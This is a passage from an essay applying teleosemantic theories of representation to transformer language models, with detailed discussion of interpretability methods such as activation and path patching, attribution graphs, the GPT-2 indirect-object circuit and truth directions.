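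Shea also offers a rough test for a state's content. The best candidate is the condition whose correlation with the state, if made stronger or weaker with everything else held fixed, would most affect success at the task. Suppose a text mixes French and English, and the language changes at 10 of 100 positions. A feature that perfectly tracked the language of the preceding words would match the next word's language at 90 positions, while one that perfectly tracked the next word's language would match it at all 100. The test therefore favours "the next word will be French" as the feature's content.

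But the test is fallible, and in ALCOVE it doesn't settle whether the content is the object or its category, because confusing two objects in the same category does no harm. The answer depends on the algorithm as a whole. Suppose that a later component combines the French feature with a sign that the quotation has ended, and writes a second feature that determines the language of the next word. The first feature would then more plausibly represent that the preceding words are French, and the second that the next word will be French. In a model without this extra step, the first feature might itself represent the next word's language. Two models could therefore have French features that respond to the same texts but differ in content because later components use them differently. Shea's theory needs no dedicated consumer, but it still makes content depend on use.

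This demands a lot of evidence, because a researcher has to understand enough of the algorithm to say what each step contributes, and current interpretability methods capture only some of what language models do. Relying on explanation also raises a philosophical worry. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that the theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves contents with no explanatory role, and Shea has replied to her. On the first point, Shea assumes in the 2018 book that causal explanations pick out objective relations of dependence, an assumption other sciences also make. If it is wrong, content is no worse off than anything else the sciences explain causally.

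In Shea's theory, structural correspondence can give states content, as correlation can. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers this possibility for language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions evidence that Llama-2 models encode spatial and temporal structure, but warns that a mapping between a model's states and the world doesn't show that the model represents the world. Models with different architectures can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

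Shea likewise holds that a correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it. Suppose the directions for French, Spanish and Italian lie close together in the stream. Their closeness would contribute to their content if later layers used it, perhaps to guess at a rare French word from its Spanish relative, but not if those layers treated each direction separately.

### Information without use

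A consumer theorist can reply that information is too common to be the basis of content. Even an untrained transformer computes its residual stream from the tokens, so its states differ between French and English texts. In a trained model, a feature for Paris would also carry information about French. If 5 per cent of words are French overall, but 12 per cent are French when the Paris feature is strong, the feature meets the definition of correlational information.

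Baker and colleagues describe the same weakness in the view that representing is just carrying information. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and on this view it plausibly represents all three. The view also has trouble explaining error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side, yet their visual states carry as much information about where things are as before.

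Neander answers that the producer must have the *function* of responding to something. An untrained network has no such function, and in a trained one, early layers acquire it only if their response has made a useful difference later on. Evolution selected the frog's visual response partly because it triggered snapping. Later use helps explain why the function exists, but for Neander it doesn't determine the content.

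Millikan questions whether a system's function can be to produce states that carry information. Hearts thump when they work properly, but thumping isn't their function, and carrying information may be a similar side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan adds that one person's visual system can't have the function of maintaining a correlation that also depends on everyone else's. Response functions avoid this second problem because they require only that a particular system respond to a particular kind of cause. But Martinez points out that Millikan's theory already includes functions of this kind, such as a chameleon's function of matching its skin to whatever it sits on. Millikan's dispute with the response-function view is therefore less about which functions exist than about whether the producer's or the consumer's function fixes the content.

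Shea answers that a correlation gives a state content only if it helps to explain how the system performs its task. The Paris feature's correlation with French does little to explain the model's predictions. Strengthening that correlation would make the feature activate on French recipes and stop activating on English guidebooks to Paris, and the model would predict worse. Shea also denies that some simple systems have representations, such as a plant that turns towards the light. The plant responds only to the sensory input itself and doesn't combine different inputs to track something more distant, so it doesn't represent the sun. A French feature that draws on accents, articles and verb endings comes much closer to doing that kind of tracking.

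Both answers exclude most unused information by appealing to use, Neander's through the producer's history and Shea's through the whole algorithm. A consumer theorist could welcome this and still object that Neander gives use too small a role. If the model expects another French word after the closing quotation mark, the French feature is in error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. On Shea's theory, whether it is in error depends on whether a later component was supposed to detect that the quotation had ended.

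## How to test whether a component uses a feature

Millikan and Shea both make a feature's content depend on what later components do with it, so applying either theory to a transformer requires evidence that a component uses the feature. That evidence could come from the component's weights, from its response to the feature in a running model, or from the effect of that response on the model's predictions. People disagree about which of these is enough, and the three can lead to different conclusions about whether a component uses a feature.

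Weights alone can mislead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly features in an 18-layer language model connect to one another, using only the directions that each feature reads and writes. Many of the strongest connections to a feature for saying the name of a game came from features with no clear relation to games. When millions of features share one stream, some overlap by accident, and the overlap has no effect if the two features are never active in the same text. When they weighted each connection by how often its two features were active together, many more of the top connections made sense.

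Looking only at the model's predictions can miss a component that responds strongly to the feature, because a later component may cancel its output. It seems best to treat a component's weights as evidence that it could read the feature, its response as evidence that it does, and the model's predictions as evidence that reading the feature is useful, which Millikan's theory requires of a consumer.

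### From overlap to patching

The neuron from the earlier example shows how the basic tests differ. It adds twice the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold of 1. Each unit of the feature contributes 0.6 to that input in every text, but we can't tell from this overlap whether the neuron ever passes its threshold. In a text where the feature has strength 3, it contributes 1.8, so the neuron passes its threshold and adds 1.6.

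Ablation means removing the feature and measuring what changes. Setting the feature's strength to zero turns the neuron off, so its output falls by 1.6. But zero is an arbitrary value. If the feature's average strength in similar texts is 2, the neuron usually adds 0.4, and later components may depend on this amount as if it were a constant. Replacing the strength with its average keeps the 0.4, so the measured effect is the remaining 1.2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, and uses averages instead.

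Activation patching replaces the feature's strength with its strength in another text. To find what makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a researcher can save an activation from that prompt and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation matters for recalling the location. For a feature with direction v and length 1, the patch is:

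new stream = old stream + (strength in the other text − strength in this text) × v

The choice of the other text determines what the test can detect. The two prompts here differ only in the landmark, so the patch can't reveal components that respond to the form of the sentence. Ablation and patching also change the feature for every later component at once. If the prediction changes, some later component must have responded, but the test doesn't identify which.

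### Patching a single path

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes what one component receives from another. To test whether a later head reads an earlier head's output through its query, for example, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and on an altered text, and save the activations.
2. Run the original text again with the earlier head's output taken from the altered text and all other heads held at their original outputs.
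3. Save the query that the later head computes in this run.
4. Run the original text once more, replacing only that query, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logits shows how much the prediction depends on this connection. In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLP layers recompute their outputs in step 2, so a "direct" path between two heads may pass through the MLP layers between them.

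Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They give each reader its own copy of everything that feeds into it. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a stream that starts as x. With a separate copy of the input for each path, the output is:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

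Changing only x₃ tests whether f₁ reads what f₀ wrote, because f₀'s direct contribution to the output comes from x₁ and stays the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The simplest account is that an induction head's queries and values read the current token directly, and its keys read only what the previous-token head wrote. To test this, they ran every other path into the two induction heads on an unrelated text and measured the change in loss on each token. The account scored 28 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means that the loss never changed and 0 per cent means that the account did no better than assuming the induction heads didn't matter.

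Much of the missing part came from other first-layer heads, some of which attend to their own position and write a transformed copy of the current token. Letting the induction heads read such copies through their values raised the score for values from 64 to 86 per cent, and doing the same for queries raised that score from 49 to 73 per cent. With a similar change to the keys, the whole account reached 49 per cent. So the induction heads in this model read considerably more than the textbook explanation includes. The measure is strict, though, because an error that raises the loss on one token can't cancel one that lowers it on another.

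### Estimating effects from gradients

Testing every path separately takes a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how fast a result changes with each activation. For a feature, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (strength in altered text − strength in original text) × ∂m/∂s

Here s is the feature's strength, m is the measured result, such as a difference between two logits, and ∂m/∂s is the gradient in the original run. For a connection, or edge, between two components, the estimate is:

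estimated effect = (sender's output in altered text − sender's output in original text) · ∂m/∂(receiver's input)

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching can find a circuit with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

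The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly with the feature's strength, so it is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear. At strength 3, each unit of the feature changes the example neuron's output by 1.2. The estimated reduction from lowering the strength to 1 is therefore 2.4, but the true reduction is 1.6 because the neuron's output can't fall below zero. At strength 1, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero, so the estimated effect of raising the strength to 3 is zero, while the true effect is an increase of 1.6.

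Attention can cause equally large errors in gradient estimates. In the earlier "Harry Potter" example, removing the matching feature reduces the induction head's attention to "Potter" from 94 per cent to 10 per cent. The gradient predicts a fall only to about 67 per cent, because attention changes slowly when it is already close to 100 per cent.

The choice of result can also make the method useless. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* points out that the KL divergence from the model's original predictions is zero before any change and can never be negative, so the original run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The paper avoids this by using measures specific to each task. Averaging the gradients at several points between the two activations also improves the estimate. For the neuron, the average gradient between strengths 1 and 3 is 0.8 per unit, which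 gives the correct effect of 1.6. Even a good estimate is better for finding candidate readers than for confirming them.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known application of these tests is Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object task. In this task, described earlier, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence about John and Mary with the name that isn't repeated. Over 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

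Their altered texts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the fact that a name had occurred twice. They started at the logits and used path patching to work back to the heads that mattered, then to the heads that those heads read. The main connections were:

| Writers | Readers | Input | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 | Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | Keys | Patching lowers the logit difference |
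| Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, and the induction heads | Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Values | Altering the writers' position signal has at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition heads | Mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Queries | Patching shifts attention from "Mary" to the first "John" |
| Mover heads | Unembedding | Final stream | Patching greatly lowers the logit difference |

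The inhibition heads write two signals. One identifies the repeated name and the other indicates where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by taking the inhibition heads' outputs from sentences in which only one signal was different. Reversing the name signal reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

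logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is coded as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is coded as 0 when it belongs to an unrelated name. The altered outputs could affect every later component, so the numbers measure the signals' total effects, not only their effects through the mover heads.

A writer can have opposite effects through different inputs of the same reader. The duplicate-token heads help the model through the inhibition heads' values, but seem to work against the correct answer through those heads' keys. Ablating a duplicate-token head would measure only the net effect, and so understate how much each input depends on that head.

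The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, a second "Mary" should make its answers less accurate. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" reduced the logit difference to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the difference was 3.64. This is useful evidence because the test involves no artificial activations.

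The account still leaves out much of the model's computation. A circuit of 26 heads, with all other heads replaced by their averages, kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, in some cases by almost as much as the original logit difference. They also didn't explain what the MLP layers contribute, although the model couldn't do the task when all the MLPs after the first were removed.

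Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) add a further qualification in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. To find the position signal, they trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model choose the other name. A direction in the stream after layer 8 succeeded in about 70 per cent of cases. Directions in the outputs of single layer 8 heads never succeeded, and a direction across heads 8.6 and 8.10 together succeeded in less than 20 per cent. They also needed up to 11 of the 12 heads in layer 9 to account for that layer's part in retrieving the correct name.

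These results show that heads other than the named ones also carry the signal, but not that all heads matter equally. Leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 did the most damage in layer 8, and leaving out 9.9 did the most in layer 9. The test also counts only changed answers, so a head that supplied a third of the signal could fail every time on its own.

GPT-2 small is also less reliable at this task than its average preference for the right name might suggest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of cases. The prompts may differ, but the model also sometimes predicts a word that is neither name, which probably explains part of the gap. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, which is only part of predicting the next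 word.

### Patching a dormant path

A patch can change the prediction in exactly the expected way without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit alone produces the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch has used the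 variation in the first unit to activate the second, which no actual input would do.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP to change the position signal in the indirect-object task. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 47 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Replacing the activity of the whole layer slightly increased the logit difference, so the layer doesn't seem to contribute to this signal in ordinary runs. They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

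Wu and colleagues reject the label "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include such directions. In the toy network, the third unit itself seems to fail the test. After removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output, patching along the rest changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

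However, this calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1 makes the output 5 again. Rescaling what remains of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions.

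The case against the layer 8 MLP depends on a patching experiment in GPT-2 small. Patching the layer's direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving the logit difference matters because several components share the signal, and three with the same effect would together change the answer. They also consider whether the layer might contain two position signals that normally cancel until patching separates them, but they find this less plausible, partly because random weights gave a similar result.

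Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't spurious just because it includes a part that doesn't affect the output of later weights. But the layer contributes almost nothing to this task in an ordinary run, even if it contains two signals that cancel. So a follower of Millikan would have little reason to say that the path through this layer has the function of carrying the position signal.

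### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Researchers can test 144 heads one at a time, but features may number in the millions. Ameisen and colleagues' solution is to build a substitute for the MLP layers in which the connections between features are explicit. It consists of transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output with only a few features active at once. In their version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones:

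feature's activation = f(encoder · stream)

MLP output in layer L ≈ sum, over features up to layer L, of activation × decoder for layer L

The encoder is the direction that the feature reads, the decoders are the directions it writes, and f gives zero below a threshold. For a particular text, Ameisen and colleagues then hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed. Every connection between features becomes linear, and its strength is:

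edge from feature s to feature t = activation of s × sum over paths of (decoder of s · path · encoder of t)

If a feature has activation 2 and decoder (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a later feature has encoder (1, 0, 0), the direct path through the residual stream contributes 1.2 to the later feature's input. Paths through attention heads add further terms, and the sum is the weight of the edge between the two features. Together, the edges form an attribution graph, which traces the prediction back to the input tokens. The graph is attractive for finding consumers because each edge identifies a consumer, the feature it uses and the size of that feature's contribution.

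But the components that read features in the graph belong to the substitute model, not the original. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest set of transcoder features, and the top prediction matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active at each token. For the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent with 235 active features.

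To study a particular text, researchers add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an error term. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the result behaves exactly like the original model, but only on that text. The error terms guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the graph is right. A better guide is how much of the graph leads through features instead of error terms. On one example prompt, features accounted for 80 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes, but complete paths from the tokens accounted for only 61 per cent of the influence on the output.

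Interventions on the original model give the edges some support. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and substitute models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the differences grew quickly over further layers, which makes long chains in a graph less reliable than single edges.

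Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, can also hide intermediate readers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute model with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. If the original model does pass the signal from layer to layer, the simpler cross-layer graph leaves out most of the signal's readers.

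### Adding attention

A further limitation is that these graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why a head attends to one token and not another. They leave out the queries and keys, through which the readers in the indirect-object circuit do much of their work. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by writing the stream as a sum of features and multiplying out the attention score:

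attention score = sum over query features i and key features j of aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ QᵀK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activations, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. Each term measures how much one pair of features contributes to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the edges in the graph, which identifies the heads responsible for each connection between features.

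In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Aunt Sally has already appeared in the text and Claude 3.5 Haiku must predict the word after "Aunt". The earlier graph showed only a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". Using the new method, they found that the heads responsible match features for names, especially names of aunts and uncles, at the two positions. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where these heads' attention depended on it, the model began to predict other typical names for aunts.

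This intervention gives unusually direct evidence of reading, because it changes one feature in one kind of input to a small set of heads. But the decomposition explains the score at only one position. Attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions, and the method doesn't automatically find the competing positions that matter. In another example, about the end of the Second World War, error terms hid how the model had identified the correct answer.

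*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks directly for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into contributions from particular features and measures how much remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90 per cent of the attribution to each edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, the components that read a feature in the retrained model may differ from those in the original.

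Progress on MLPs has been mixed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active features but lets the number in each layer vary. Compared with setting a limit for each layer, this raised the share of influence along complete paths by only 0.04 and the share of inputs explained by 0.008. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) casts doubt on whether such scores are the right target. It found that transcoders could reproduce MLP outputs fairly well and still change the model's predictions much more than sparse selections of the model's own neurons did. In contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons on every measure, although they selected neurons simply by discarding weak activations. If neurons can do as well as transcoders, there is less reason to accept the extra uncertainty of replacing the MLPs.

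### What a sound claim of use requires

A convincing test should keep activations within their natural range. To test features in their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues often reversed the sign of an activation, although their features are never negative in normal use. Reversing a feature for numbers ending in 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 98. This shows that later components can respond to the feature's direction, but not how they respond to the strengths that occur in normal use. Taking strengths from pairs of real texts is safer, but the tester still has to check the resulting state, because the patch in the toy network used natural strengths and still moved the second unit away from zero.

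A claim that a component uses a feature should name a path, including the reader and, for an attention head, whether it reads the feature through the query, key or value. Changing the feature throughout the residual stream can show that some component uses it, but not which one. To show that a particular head uses it, such as head 9.9, a researcher has to change only that head's input and let the effects carry through to the logits.

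The test should also include a control direction, to rule out that any change of that size would have had the same effect. A random direction is an easy control. A stricter one is another feature that is equally active in the same texts but irrelevant to the task. One can also split the feature's direction into the part that passes through the component's input weights and the part that doesn't, and check that only the first has much effect.

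Finally, the component's response should affect the task as the feature's proposed content predicts. If a feature means "not the first name", reversing it should make the model predict the first name, whatever that name is, rather than just make its predictions worse.

The position signal in GPT-2 small nearly meets all four requirements. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for it in the stream after layer 8, using strengths from pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the names. Patching the part of this direction that the three mover heads' queries can read reduced the logit difference by 127.5 per cent, enough to reverse the model's average preference. Patching the part they can't read reduced it by 13.9 per cent. But both patches changed the stream for every later component, and Makelov and colleagues suspect that other heads read the direction too. Wang and colleagues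 restricted their patches to the mover heads' queries, but they replaced the inhibition heads' whole outputs instead of this one direction. Combining the two methods would nearly complete the case that the mover heads use the feature.

A negative result from such a test is weaker evidence than a positive one, because another head may take over when the first stops responding. In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention patterns of all the others fixed. Researchers should therefore run the test both with the other heads' attention patterns fixed and with them free to change before concluding that a component doesn't use a feature.

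## What a feature represents when several components read it

Tests like these often show that several components use the same feature. This is no problem for a theory of content if they all use it in the same way, as the three mover heads in GPT-2 small seem to do with the position signal. But one component might work well only if the feature is strong when the preceding words are French, while another works well only if it is strong when the next word will be French. If a consumer's success determines what a feature represents, this feature seems to represent different things for the two components. Its content would then be consumer-relative, meaning that a feature can represent one thing for one consumer and something else, or nothing, for another.

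### Signals with several receivers

Animal signals raise the same problem. A male wolf spider courts females by waving and tapping his forelegs. Jumping spiders, which eat wolf spiders, also respond to this display because it shows them where to find prey. The females' response succeeds when the male is willing to mate, and the jumping spiders' succeeds when there is food.

Artiga's *Signaling without Cooperation* uses this case to compare two theories. On Millikan's theory, the display represents only a male willing to mate, because the males' display and the females' response evolved together, and jumping spiders merely exploit it. On Stegmann's theory, from *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2009), consumers alone determine content, so the display can represent food to a jumping spider.

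Stegmann's main argument concerns deceptive signals. Females of one firefly species imitate the flashes with which females of other species invite mating, and then eat the males that respond. The imitation seems to have the same content as the original, that a willing female is there. But the predator's flash doesn't have the function of appearing when a willing female is there, so Stegmann drops the requirement that producer and consumer cooperate. On Stegmann's account, an item represents something if a mechanism consumes it and Normally succeeds because such items correspond to something else. Artiga replies that the males simply mistake the flash for a signal. Male bees sometimes try to mate with a clump of beetle larvae that looks and smells like a female bee, and we can explain this without saying that the clump is a bee.

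Artiga's reply may settle the firefly case and still allow a feature in a transformer to have more than one content. The jumping spider doesn't count as a consumer because it didn't evolve to cooperate with the wolf spider, but the same loss shapes all the components of a transformer. If training can make a producer and a consumer cooperate, it could presumably make one producer cooperate with two consumers whose success depends on different conditions. Millikan's theory would then give the feature two contents.

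Artiga also points out two ways to read Stegmann's theory. On the first, the content of a particular display depends on who sees it. If only a jumping spider sees it, it represents food, and if nobody sees it, it represents nothing. On the second, every display has a content for each potential consumer. The second reading suits transformers better. On the first, a feature's content could change from one token to the next, because different neurons respond in different texts, and a feature would have no content wherever no component responded to it.

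Neither reading settles whether having several contents is a problem. Stegmann (2005), in *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals*, left open whether a signal with several contents has indeterminate content or whether its content only needs to be stated relative to a receiver. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Stegmann cites, considers this relativity harmless in simple systems that have no beliefs or desires.

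### Describing and directing

A state can also have two contents for a single consumer. Millikan explains this with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If it is a shopping list, it is directive, and when it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. If it is an inventory of what someone has bought, it is descriptive, and the mistake is in the list.

Like the bee's dance, a hen's food call both describes and directs. It directs the chicks to come and eat, and because this helps them only if there is food, it also describes food as present. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations. They are simpler than a description and a directive joined together. A system can use a purely descriptive state only if it can combine it with a goal, and a purely directive state only if it can combine it with facts. The chicks don't need to do either,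 because the call leads directly to movement.

Millikan suggests that a human intention may both guide a person's action and describe what they are going to do, so that they can plan around it. The intention then has two uses, but the directive and the description have the same content. So a state with two uses doesn't necessarily represent two different conditions.

A late feature that promotes "hair" resembles the hen's call because it both describes "hair" as likely and directs the model to predict it. The unembedding turns this feature directly into a higher logit. The early feature for "primary" seems more descriptive, since later components combine it with other information before it affects the prediction. If a head and the unembedding read the same feature, it might be only descriptive for the head but also directive for the unembedding.

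### A quantity for one reader and a threshold for another

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the feature is the direction (1, 0), so its strength is the first coordinate. A head reads this coordinate through its value weights. A neuron has input weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1.5, and outputs zero whenever the weighted sum plus the bias is negative.

| Stream | Head receives | Neuron's input | Neuron's output |
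|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.6 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

The head receives every difference in strength, but the neuron gives the same output for all strengths up to 2.5 when the second coordinate is zero.

To give these numbers a meaning, suppose the feature's strength normally equals the number of open brackets in a piece of computer code. The head carries the number to a later position, where the model uses it to close the right number of brackets. The neuron helps the model to start a new line when at least three brackets are open, and the layers after it respond only to whether it is on. The two readers then have different conditions for success:

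| Open brackets | Feature's strength | For the head | For the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | 3 | Wrong | Correct |
| 1 | 2 | Wrong | Correct |
| 2 | 3 | Wrong | Wrong |

A strength of 3 represents exactly three open brackets for the head but at least three for the neuron. Someone who looked only at the feature's correlations would probably say that the feature represents the number of open brackets, and would miss that two of the three errors in the table make no difference to the neuron.

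The feature strength needed to turn the neuron on also depends on the rest of the stream. If the second coordinate is 1, a feature strength of 2 gives an input of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the neuron turns on. What the feature represents for the neuron therefore depends on another feature, and the neuron arguably consumes the combination rather than either feature alone.

The neuron is a threshold detector only because no later component uses differences in the size of its output. Its output rises to 0.9 at a strength of 4, and if a later component used this rise, the neuron would pass on a quantity too, though only for strengths above 2.5.

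### Four possible answers

**Separate contents.** Stegmann's approach accepts both contents, "exactly three" for the head and "at least three" for the neuron. This fits the facts about each reader, but it makes what the feature represents depend on which reader is specified. If the feature has strength 3 when four brackets are open, it is wrong for the head but not for the neuron. A feature with dozens of readers could have dozens of contents, though many would probably be the same. Researchers usually give each feature a single label, which might be accurate for only some of its readers.

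**A shared condition.** One could instead look for a single condition that explains every reader's success. In the bracket example, that condition would be the exact number of open brackets, because both readers succeed if the feature's strength matches it. But this is more detail than the neuron needs. Artiga notes that Millikan's theory uses the least detailed explanation of how a consumer has done its job, and for the neuron that explanation mentions only whether at least three brackets are open. The approach does worse when neither reader's condition implies the other's. If one reader needs the preceding words to be French and another needs the next word to be French, the shared content could be that both are French. The feature would then be wrong after the closing quotation mark in the English novel, even for the first reader, whose condition is met there. A broader condition, such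 as the passage being in French, avoids this but no longer explains exactly when each reader succeeds.

A third possibility is that the reader that contributes most to the model's predictions determines what the feature represents. This gives a single answer but requires a measure of importance, and direct and total effects can rank readers differently. A slight change in training could also reverse the ranking. The feature would then change from representing exactly three brackets to representing at least three, even though both readers still worked almost as before.

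**No determinate content.** One could deny that a feature has any determinate content when its readers need different things. Since most features probably have several readers, this could leave few features with determinate content. In a milder version, the content is indeterminate only between the conditions that the readers need. A strength of 3 with two open brackets would then be definitely wrong, because it is wrong for both readers, while a strength of 3 with four open brackets would be neither right nor wrong. This keeps some of the ordinary idea of error but leaves out that the second case is right for one reader and wrong for the other.

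Giving the feature a separate content for each reader seems to lose the least information, because we can still say when all the readers need the same condition or when the feature is wrong for all of them. The other options discard differences needed to explain why one reader failed and another didn't. But each separate content is only as well supported as the evidence about that particular reader, and there is little such evidence for some of the most studied features.

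### Early interventions on truth directions

Truth directions are directions in the residual stream along which true and false statements differ. The best-known early experiments on them are in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which used LLaMA-2 models. They gave a model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a third to label, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." When they patched in states from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", three groups of states affected the answer. One was at the city's name, one at the end of the statement, and one where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the states at the end of the statement represented whether it was true.

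They found a direction by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones, using statements about cities and their negations. They then added it to the states at the end of false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. With the score defined as the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements was:

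effect = (score after the change − usual score for false statements) / (usual score for true statements − usual score for false statements)

If false statements usually scored −0.6 and true ones 0.8, and the change raised the false statements' score to 0.59, the effect would be 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85. The 13-billion-parameter model showed an effect of this size. Making true statements look false had an effect of 0.97. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although such probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

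The result is harder to interpret because Marks and Tegmark also tested a direction taken from text that contained no factual statements and differed only in whether the last token was likely. This direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though probes trained on the same text were poor at telling true statements from false ones. True statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable text, which may explain these effects. The components that responded could have been using something closer to plausibility than to truth.

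These experiments show that something after the statement uses the direction, or one that overlaps with it, to choose between TRUE and FALSE. They don't show which components do so, or what the direction does when nobody asks for a verdict.

### Truth in ordinary text

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and measured where the model placed a later hypothesis along it. They concluded that these directions are among the causes of the model's inferences from context. So later components also seem to use the truth of one statement to assess another, before the model gives any verdict.

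Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied how tracking truth could help a model continue a text. They argue that it helps because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects a false statement can therefore predict better by becoming less confident that the next statement will be true.

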